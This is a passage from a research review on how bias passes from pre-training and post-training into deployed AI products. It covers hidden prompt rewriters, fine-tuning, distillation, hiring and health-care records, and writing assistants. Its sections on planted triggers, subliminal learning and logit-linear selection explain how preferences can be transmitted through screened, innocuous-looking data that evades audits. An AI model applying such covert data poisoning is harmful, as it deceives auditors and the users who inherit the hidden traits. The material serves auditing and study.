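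The gap narrowed with more preference data, but overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after that much training. So a value that a model acquires in post-training may ultimately come from the web pages that a different model learned from. In that case the bias comes from both data and design, because the developer chose whose data to inherit.

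### Stereotypes from a hidden rewriting step

Some bias enters a product without any change to the main model. When someone asks a commercial image generator for a picture, a language model often rewrites the request before the image model receives it. Users typically can't turn this off, and the web versions don't show them the new text. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined this step in two systems from OpenAI and one from Google. The study used 8,960 prompts covering 280 everyday scenes, such as a living room. Each scene appeared once in English without a country and 31 times with a named place, in a language spoken there.

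The rewritten prompts for the United States were the most similar to those that named no country. For many other places, the rewriter added stock details regardless of the subject. For Swiss and Nordic settings, 77% to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of ten typical words, such as "snow" or "chalet". The rewriter also added pyramids to prompts about Egypt and sombreros to prompts about Mexico. Some local detail is reasonable when the user has named a country, but snow has little relevance to a picture about Finnish politics.

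This alone doesn't show that the rewriter causes stereotyped pictures, because an image model might draw a sombrero anyway. Urman and colleagues therefore gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriting step. With the rewritten prompts, the pictures of Australia gained kangaroos and the outback, and those of Britain gained pubs and cobblestones, details that were not typical with the original prompts. India was a partial exception, since the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

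The main experiment covered one rewriter and four English-speaking settings, with a smaller check on Switzerland, so the cause is less certain for places such as Egypt. The experiment also doesn't show why the rewriter does this. In the newest system, the rewriter is GPT-5.4 nano, a language model with its own pre-training and post-training, and OpenAI may have instructed it to add vivid detail. Still, anyone who tested only the image model would have missed much of the problem, and retraining that model would not have fixed it.

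### Did post-training create the bias or reveal it?

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different kinds of bias. Pre-training directly teaches a model which words go together, so stereotyped associations unsurprisingly appear early. Training a model as an assistant forces it to choose whether to take a side in a border dispute, which ordinary web text doesn't. The two kinds of bias could well have different origins.

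The harder case is a bias that a test finds only after post-training, such as Qwen's preference for China. Post-training may have created the bias or revealed one already in the base model. The difference matters to a company that builds its own assistant on Qwen's base model. The company avoids the preference if Alibaba's post-training created it, but if the base model contains it, training on the company's own harmless example answers could bring it out.

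Simple sharpening, as in the Japan example, can't explain Qwen's result. Sharpening multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, and no positive number turns −0.15 into +2.91. Even if the base model's score were +0.04, the top of the margin of error, the factor would have to be more than 70. So either post-training added a preference or the base model had one that the test didn't detect.

Bladon and Bent lean towards the first explanation for Qwen, partly because the base model gave almost all of its probability to the letters A and B. But a model guessing blindly between the letters would do the same, and would also score close to zero. A simple control would be to ask the base model a factual question about the same scenario, such as whose aircraft entered whose airspace. If it can't answer, its neutral score is weak evidence that it has no bias. The second explanation is plausible too.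 The belief bias in T5 was invisible until post-training, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already represent several distinct kinds of moral concern, which post-training rearranges but does not introduce.

Bladon and Bent propose testing the intermediate versions of Olmo next. That would show when a preference appears, but both explanations allow it to appear in post-training. To separate them, researchers would have to vary both stages. They could pre-train two models on data that differ only in how much text favors the Chinese government, and then give each model two kinds of post-training, one neutral and one that favors China. These are the log-odds of favoring China that each explanation predicts, with invented numbers:

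| Explanation | Little favorable text, neutral post-training | Little favorable text, favorable post-training | Much favorable text, neutral post-training | Much favorable text, favorable post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training creates the bias | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Post-training reveals a tilt from the data | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The bias needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The third column is the most informative, because a bias that appears there after neutral post-training must come from the data. Real results would probably be a mixture, and the researchers would need several runs of each combination to separate the effects from chance. Besides testing the answers a user would see, they would need a test that works on base models, such as comparing the probabilities of matched sentences.

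Parts of this experiment exist already. Cross-tuning varies the example answers, but its base models differ in too many ways. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) comes closer, because it first trained models on text that expresses compassion for animals and then gave them different kinds of post-training. The compassion survived training on code but weakened with training to be helpful. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 base models that differ only in their data. Each has about a billion parameters, so giving them all the same two sets of example answers would take fairly little compute. The models' data wasn't designed to vary in its treatment of China, but the experiment could at least show whether differences in stereotypes between base models grow, shrink or stay the same after identical post-training.

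## Experiments on whether bias survives fine-tuning, copying and a change of supplier

Deployers adapt a model by writing a prompt for it, fine-tuning it on their own examples, or training a smaller model on its answers. Any of these could keep the original model's bias, weaken it or add a new one. The first experiments used small classifiers, which sort text or images into categories, and their results explain much of what researchers have found since.

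### From partisan text to content moderation

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, traced a political lean from the training text into a finished tool. They took RoBERTa, an early language model that fills in missing words, and continued its pre-training on left- or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then used a quiz of 62 political statements to score each version on social issues from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03, though most of the other shifts were small.

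The researchers fine-tuned the original and the four partisan versions on identical examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. On one hate speech dataset, overall accuracy hardly differed, ranging from 88.3% to 88.8%. The results for particular targets differed more:

| Extra pre-training text | Hate speech against Black people | Against LGBTQ+ people | Against white people | Against men |
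|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and the right-leaning ones were mostly better when the target was white people or men. Each group was also stricter than the other about misinformation from outlets of the opposite leaning. Most of these gaps are only a point or two, so some could be chance, and the result for men breaks the pattern. A platform that compared the hate speech classifiers by overall accuracy would have seen almost no difference between them.

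### Planted biases that outlast new training

Experimenters can follow a bias more easily if they put it there themselves. For *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and trained an image classifier on them. They then fine-tuned it for other tasks, using photos without squares. When they added a square to test photos, the fine-tuned classifier made more mistakes than one originally trained on clean data. The effect persisted when they retrained the whole network instead of only the last layer, though it was weaker. The effect didn't depend on how many of the original photos had squares.

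A very simple classifier shows why fine-tuning can leave a bias alone. Suppose it multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. For each new example, training changes the weights in proportion to

$$(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the list of features, $y_i$ is the correct label (0 or 1) and $\sigma(w^\top x_i)$ is the classifier's predicted probability. The part in brackets is the size of the error. If one of the features is "has a yellow square", its value is 0 in every new photo, so its weight changes by the error times 0. The classifier can train on such photos forever without unlearning what it learned about squares. In a real network many features share the same weights, which is probably why full fine-tuning weakened the bias even without any squares in the data.

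Ordinary biases can persist in the same way. Classifiers trained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on a dataset of animals and vehicles with no tennis balls, and pasting a yellow circle onto a photo still skewed its answers. A classifier trained only on the animal and vehicle dataset did not have this problem.

### When new data overwrites an old bias

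Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They started with a model trained to tell men from women and fine-tuned it on 1,024 photos of faces to recognise another attribute, such as eye bags. They measured bias as the difference in false-alarm rates between women and men. For seven of the 11 attributes tested, the fine-tuned classifier was no more biased than one built on a less gendered model.

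For the other four, including earrings and eye bags, the original model mattered. Inherited bias was more likely if the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the new data, if it was harder to see than gender, or if there were few new photos. Removing the original model's influence took about 512 photos for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Changing the balance of the photos also helped, even when their total number stayed at 1,024. In one test, women made up 20% of the faces with eye bags. Using newly collected photos to raise this to 30% reduced the gap in false alarms from 0.46 to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% reduced the gap to 0.05 with a small loss. A developer who can't collect more photos can give some of the existing ones more weight in training, but this reduced the gap less, from 0.45 to 0.34 at the 30% level and to 0.17 at the 40% level.

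The same approach helped with a geographical bias. Wang and Russakovsky took a model pre-trained on ImageNet, whose photos come mostly from richer countries, and tested how well it recognised household objects in a more diverse collection. When they fine-tuned it on 128 photos, a tenth of them from that collection, the right answer was among its top five guesses only 8.4% of the time. When they raised the share to a fifth, about 13 more photos, the figure rose to 21.7%. A model pre-trained on diverse photos got 13.1% with the original mixture, so those few extra photos helped more than diverse pre-training did.

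Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the earlier study found more persistent bias because it froze most of the network. This is only part of the explanation, since the yellow square also had an effect after full fine-tuning. The contents of the new photos matter too, as Salman and colleagues' own results show:

| New photos | Only the last layer retrained | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Bias persists | Bias persists but is weaker |
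| Squares spread evenly over all categories | Bias partly persists | Bias disappears |

Wang and Russakovsky's photos included men and women both with and without eye bags, so training could correct the association. Fine-tuning therefore seems to remove a bias reliably only if the new examples contradict it and the weights that produce it can change. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of refund requests, for example, will probably not change its assumptions about family law.

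Language models fit this explanation too. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, fine-tuned BERT, an early model from Google, to guess people's occupations from short biographies. Adding random noise to some of BERT's weights before fine-tuning made little difference to the finished classifier's gender bias. The share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data predicted that bias better than BERT's own associations did. Using equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies didn't reduce the bias, because other words still revealed gender, but removing the 75 words most closely associated with the pronouns did reduce it.

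The paper's title is an overstatement, however. In a second task, flagging toxic comments, the classifier treated the word "gay" as toxic even on its own. Baksi and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned such identity terms from the fine-tuning data. This reduced the bias only in a model with no pre-training, because BERT had already learned the association from other text and now had no examples to correct it. A deployer who removes a sensitive subject from the fine-tuning data can therefore preserve the bias they hoped to avoid.

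Corrections can survive fine-tuning as well. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a hate speech classifier to rely less on the names of groups, such as "Muslim", and then fine-tuned it on new examples without repeating the correction. It scored 10.0 on a measure of unequal false alarms between groups, compared with 21.5 for an ordinary classifier and 4.8 for one corrected during the final training. A corrected starting model helps a deployer, but less than applying the correction during fine-tuning.

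Studies of the internals of newer models also suggest that bias survives post-training. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training mostly leaves stereotypes in the same layers. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes adjustments to the weights of Llama and Mistral base models that reduced stereotypes both in those models and in the assistants built from them. This would be hard to explain if post-training had replaced the original associations.

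### When the deployer only writes a prompt

Many deployers never change a model's weights, so they can't overwrite any bias in it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four open models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as a nurse, a surgeon and "she", and tested which person each model matched to the pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation for "he" than for "she", first from the probabilities it gave to different continuations and then from its answers to a written question. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

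Most earlier studies found little connection between a model's bias before and after adaptation. They looked at fine-tuning, usually of older models like BERT. Many used one measure of bias before fine-tuning and a different one afterwards, so a weak correlation could simply mean that the two tests measured different things.

The size of the bias can change even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, asking the question in a prompt reduced the average gap between "he" and "she" from 22% to 10%, although occupations still favored the same pronoun. In Falcon 40B, the gap fell only from 29% to 28%. The correlation was weaker for some other kinds of bias. For nationality, it was as low as 0.42, so a test of gender bias may reveal little about how a model's assumptions about countries carry over.

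### Sharing data and sharing a model

If adaptation leaves part of a model's bias in place, products built on the same model should tend to fail the same people. Bommasani and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced the homogenisation ratio. They found clear evidence that sharing training data has this effect, but mixed evidence that sharing a model does.

The data experiments used German credit records and American census records. The researchers trained three classifiers on the census data to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all three classifiers learned from the same people, while in the other, each learned from a separate group drawn from the same population. The two versions had almost identical error rates, but the classifiers trained on shared data more often failed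 the same individuals. There were exceptions, and the difference between the versions shrank as the samples grew, since large samples of one population resemble each other. The overlap in failures was much smaller when the researchers looked at racial groups instead of individuals, so an audit by race alone would have missed most of it.

The experiment on shared models tested two classifiers that detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. It compared three ways of building them: training only a final layer on top of CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web; fine-tuning all of CLIP; and training a new network from scratch. The networks trained from scratch had the most overlap in their failures, and the fine-tuned versions had the least. The researchers had expected the networks trained from scratch to have the least, because they shared no model.

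The researchers suspect that the networks trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one small set of celebrity photos, while CLIP's broader training diluted those quirks. In a similar text experiment with RoBERTa, training only a final layer again led to more overlap than fine-tuning. A method that changed just 0.08% of the parameters led to about as little overlap as changing all of them, so the number of shared parameters doesn't predict how similar the failures will be.

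These results don't show that a common foundation model is harmless. The text experiment had no version without a shared model, and both models were far smaller than those in use today. The 2022 experiments also did not test prompting, which might be closer to training a final layer than to fine-tuning because it leaves all the weights shared.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). If the teacher's answers contain an opinion, the student can learn it, as Bhatia and colleagues' model learned neutrality from old ChatGPT conversations. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports that, among models that handle both images and text, students inherit their teachers' biases and failures.

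Distillation does not copy a model's biases exactly. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that it can change a model's social biases without affecting its scores on standard tests. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a teacher model's corrections passed on well to student models of similar size, but that distillation could also make a student rely more on misleading shortcuts. A company that distils a corrected model into a small, cheap one may therefore lose part of the correction.

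A student model can also pick up preferences that nobody can see in its training data, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, as later papers describe it, a teacher model told to love an animal such as owls wrote lists of numbers. The researchers kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the teacher's base model on them. This student often named owls when asked for its favorite animal.

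The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When all of a student's weights could change freely, it named cats 3% of the time. Another student kept its original weights and learned only a low-rank adapter, a small addition that here could change each weight matrix in just one direction. It named cats 87% of the time.

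The researchers tentatively suggest that training a constrained student model requires a simple change that makes all the numbers more likely, and that the simplest such change also gives the model a preference for cats. Training on more lists strengthened the effect, but repeating the same lists did not. Adapters are a standard way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources, so these conditions are not unusual.

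Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and was strongest in medium-sized adapters (LoRA is the usual kind of low-rank adapter). Feng, Springer and colleagues attribute the peak at medium size to poorly chosen learning rates, and they found that full fine-tuning can also transmit a preference with far more data.

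Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's usual system prompt in place. With one size of adapter, the student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. An auditor who used a different prompt from the deployer's could easily miss such a preference.

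The student need not be a copy of the teacher, but it helps a great deal. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests with small open models. They counted a transfer when a student was more likely to name the animal than any of the comparison students:

| Teacher and student | Share of runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
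|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models for any of three animals, whichever model was the teacher. The two results are compatible, because six tests could easily miss a weak effect that appears in a minority of runs.

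Preferences pass between different models more easily if the student model gets more than numbers. In a second experiment by Tang and colleagues, student models wrote text and learned from the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs, even though the researchers had screened the text for mentions of bears. This method requires the teacher's probabilities, so a company that can buy only finished answers can't use it.

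A model's finished answers can also carry a preference. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher model that favoured a country, such as the United Kingdom, answered ordinary requests. Models from other families picked up the preference when trained on those answers, even after filters had removed every answer that seemed to mention the country. Later work found subtle traces in the data that people and language models could often spot by reading it.

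A biased model can even pass on a preference without writing anything. In a method called logit-linear selection, it only chooses examples from an existing set of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $p$, a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$, and gets the score

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and $s$ is an instruction such as "You love owls". The score is high if the instruction makes the model favor the preferred answer more strongly. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the preference, although each pair looks harmless by itself. Somebody searching the data for biased documents might find none, because the bias is in the selection.

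Nearly all of these experiments involve simple preferences, usually for animals, that researchers planted on purpose. They don't show how much of an accidental bias, such as a tendency to assume American law applies, would pass through unrelated data. When the teacher model's answers are about law, the student can learn that assumption directly from the text, so visible content is probably the more important route.

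### Changing supplier

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that switching to a competitor's model to escape bias will help less than a buyer might hope. On a benchmark with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a separate comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

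The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong, not to all of the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old model gets 200 questions wrong and the new one gets 100 of those wrong too. The new model would then give the same wrong answer on 60 of the 200, a different wrong answer on 40, and the right answer on 100. Some of the agreement may come from the questions themselves, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. That matters for explaining the errors, but a customer who gets the same wrong answer from both suppliers gains nothing on that question by switching.

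Changing companies makes little difference by itself. After adjusting for other factors, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first benchmark, and 7 points more often on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect. On the first benchmark, the study's regression implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. A buyer who moves to a more accurate model will get fewer errors, but those that remain are more likely to match the errors of other accurate models.

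Switching suppliers may occasionally change very little. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Variety among suppliers still reduces the number of applicants rejected by every firm. In the study's simulated job market, which used real résumés, 20 firms with the same vacancy each picked a model at random, and about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all the firms had shared one model, the same 25% of applicants would have got every interview and the other 75% would have got none.

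The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. Firms made the best hires when they all used then-recent models from different companies, although those models' errors were more alike than the errors of randomly chosen models. Among firms using language models, those sharing a single model made the worst hires. When firms shared a single model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts, and sending many applications helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. These results come from only 60 résumés and from models that are now old, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

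Whether a buyer gains from switching suppliers depends on which bias is the problem. A new supplier could well remove a habit that comes from one company's post-training, but probably not the American default, which Mor-Lan and colleagues found in nearly all of the 32 models they tested. The buyer can check by giving both models the same cases with known local answers and counting the errors they share.

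The buyer should not use the old model to grade the new one. In the same study, models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. They often overrated models from their own developer even more. The buyer should also check the data used to adapt the new model. If it includes the old model's answers to customers, fine-tuning on it could teach the new model the bias that the buyer changed supplier to avoid.

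## Records of deployed systems: hiring, health care and users' own judgements

Experiments can show that a bias passes from a model into a product, but not whether it has kept anyone from getting a job. Researchers need records of real decisions to find that out, and companies seldom release them.

### Four million job applications through one vendor

The first records of this kind to cover many employers come from pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. For their 2026 hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their contract, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not block the findings.

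Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants whose results were similar enough to the employees'. The rest, about 42%, probably had little chance of an interview, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

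The employers shared technology in two ways. Forty-two models served more than one company, and an applicant assessed twice by the same model would get the same score. But very few people applied to two companies that used the same model. The games were a more common link. Twelve of them were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused each person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications to every pymetrics client during that time.

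Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed rates. But this affected few people. Only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% amounts to about 21 people, and 84% of all applicants applied to only one.

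To find out whether applying more widely would have helped, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with usable results got recommendations from at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that person had actually faced. Each person had to apply to 25 of these models before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. The simulation used real models and game results but imaginary applications, and only 19 people in the records applied to 20 or more positions.

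The overlap may mean only that some applicants suited none of the jobs they applied for, and the researchers had no separate measure of ability to check this. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Shared rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently, so the researchers suggest that the excess in the hiring records may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fictitious CVs were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and separate recruiters would probably reject some of the same people too. The records also don't show whether anyone stayed unemployed as a result, which Hedden and Raghavan would dispute.

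### Why the overall figures looked fair

American regulators may investigate an employer for "adverse impact" if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group and the gap is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had applied this test to all applications together and found no such gap. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the combined data, but a different one when they tested each position separately:

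| Group | Share recommended overall | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |

Combining the data lets an advantage in one job cancel out a disadvantage in another. Suppose two jobs each attract 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. For the first job, the software recommends 80% of the Black applicants and 70% of the white ones. For the second, it recommends 30% and 50%. Overall, it recommends 55% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones, a ratio of 0.92, which passes the test. But the ratio for the second job is 0.6, and a Black applicant who wants that job gains nothing from the higher recommendation rate for Black applicants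 in the first.

If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have got through. The figure of 10.6% covers the 772 positions with enough data and is corrected for the false positives that come from running hundreds of tests; without the correction it is 17.6%. Most applicants did not state their race, so the researchers think they have underestimated the total.

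Although the employers shared a vendor and all the models relied on the same 12 games, almost nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact against Black applicants. A client influences its model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples, so that choice may explain why results differed between positions. The researchers couldn't check this because they couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models. The company also tries to remove bias from each model, and the records don't show why this fell short for some positions.

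The records also show only what the models recommended, and the researchers don't know whom the employers hired. Because the models scored how applicants played games, the results may not apply to software that reads CVs, including language models. The data ends in 2022, when another company acquired pymetrics, and the researchers know of no way to get comparable data from other vendors.

### A health-care bias with a known cause

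American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, and it affected millions of people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same risk score.

The cause was the label, the quantity the algorithm had learned to predict. The label was the cost of a patient's care, used as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist regularly and the other can't get an appointment. The second person's care costs less, so an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will give that person a lower score. Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Checking its accuracy would not have revealed the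 problem, because it predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes.

Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they knew the label and could compare it with other information about patients' health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports 84%.

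The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure projects who would qualify and doesn't measure whether anyone's health improved. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center. However, the manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to that center.

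The pymetrics models may have a similar fault, since a candidate can resemble a company's current staff without being good at the job. To test this, researchers would need the training examples and an independent measure of performance. A chatbot would be even harder to test, because its answer about family law depends on billions of documents and several stages of training, whereas cost was a single column of data that the researchers could replace.

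### Whether biased suggestions change people's opinions

Patients and job applicants have no say in their scores, but people who ask a chatbot for help can reject what it writes. The effect of a chatbot's bias therefore depends partly on how much of the chatbot's output users accept.

The clearest evidence comes from assistants that researchers biased on purpose. In an early experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say they held that opinion themselves.

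*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey afterwards found that participants' opinions had moved towards the assistant's position and that most were unaware of the bias. Telling them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

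*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen even when people accept only suggestions they agree with. Its participants did so, but they spent their time judging the assistant's ideas and could not judge the ones it left out. Someone with mixed feelings about the death penalty could therefore write a sincere but one-sided essay. The paper does not claim to prove that this causes the change in opinion.

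People also defer to a biased model on simpler tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. When a biased AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. A model's influence can also reduce a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, stereotypical character descriptions from GPT-3.5 strengthened people's gender stereotypes, while descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed them. Neither study tested an ordinary assistant in normal use, so the results don't show how strongly such an assistant would influence its users.

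### What ordinary assistants do to people's writing

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals. For each proposal, they wrote a paragraph themselves, then got one from an assistant, which they could edit until it reflected their view. They left 77% of the assistants' paragraphs unchanged, and 63% of the time they preferred the assistant's version to their own.

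About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved. With an assistant's help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed richer and better educated. The three models changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure and by similar amounts, so switching from one to another would probably not have solved the problem.

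Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, yet warning them that this could happen had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Röttger and colleagues had more success when the model wrote several drafts and software picked the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, down from 59%, partly because the drafts also made them seem less confident and clear. A company that wants people to like its assistant therefore has little reason to use this method.

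The AI paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. The gap was 2.9 points where the assistant had changed readers' impressions a lot, and not significant where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion probably makes the text more persuasive. But the assistants changed impressions most when the original was weak, so part of the gap may come from comparing the AI with poor writers.

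Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether AI edits favor one side of a debate. They told nine models to edit human-written posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics while preserving the original meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The models tended to shift texts in one direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. If they had only made posts more emphatic, the changes on the two sides would have roughly cancelled out.

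Models from different companies had largely similar biases, which Tsirtsis and colleagues think may reflect overlapping training data. Models' answers to opinion questions only roughly predicted how they would edit (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, their answers were positive, but their edits tended to make other people's posts more negative. An audit that relies only on opinion questions could therefore miss a bias in editing. The experiment involved no users, so it doesn't show how many of these edits people would accept.

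### Indian writers and American suggestions

An assistant can also change how people write about their own culture. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about a favorite food, festival and public figure, and to draft an email in English asking for leave. About half of them got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food.

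A classifier could tell Indian from American texts 90.6% of the time when they were written without AI suggestions, and 83.5% of the time when they were written with them. For the emails, which had no festivals or dishes to reveal the writer's culture, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Essays about Diwali written without AI often described worship rituals, while those written with it tended to mention family gatherings and gifts. The suggestions made Indian texts more like unaided American ones and, to a lesser extent, American texts more like unaided Indian ones. Many of the statistical tests compare thousands of pairs of essays, but all the pairs come from the same 118 people, so the findings are less certain than the test results imply.

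The suggestions had no clear effect on what people chose to write about. Christmas was the favorite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians without AI (12.5%) and 5 of the 36 with it (13.9%). A smaller share chose an Indian public figure with AI than without it (44% compared with 54%), but with so few people this could easily be chance. Indian writers accepted more suggestions than Americans and gained less speed from each one. A model that assumes an American user can therefore slow other users down even when they correct it.

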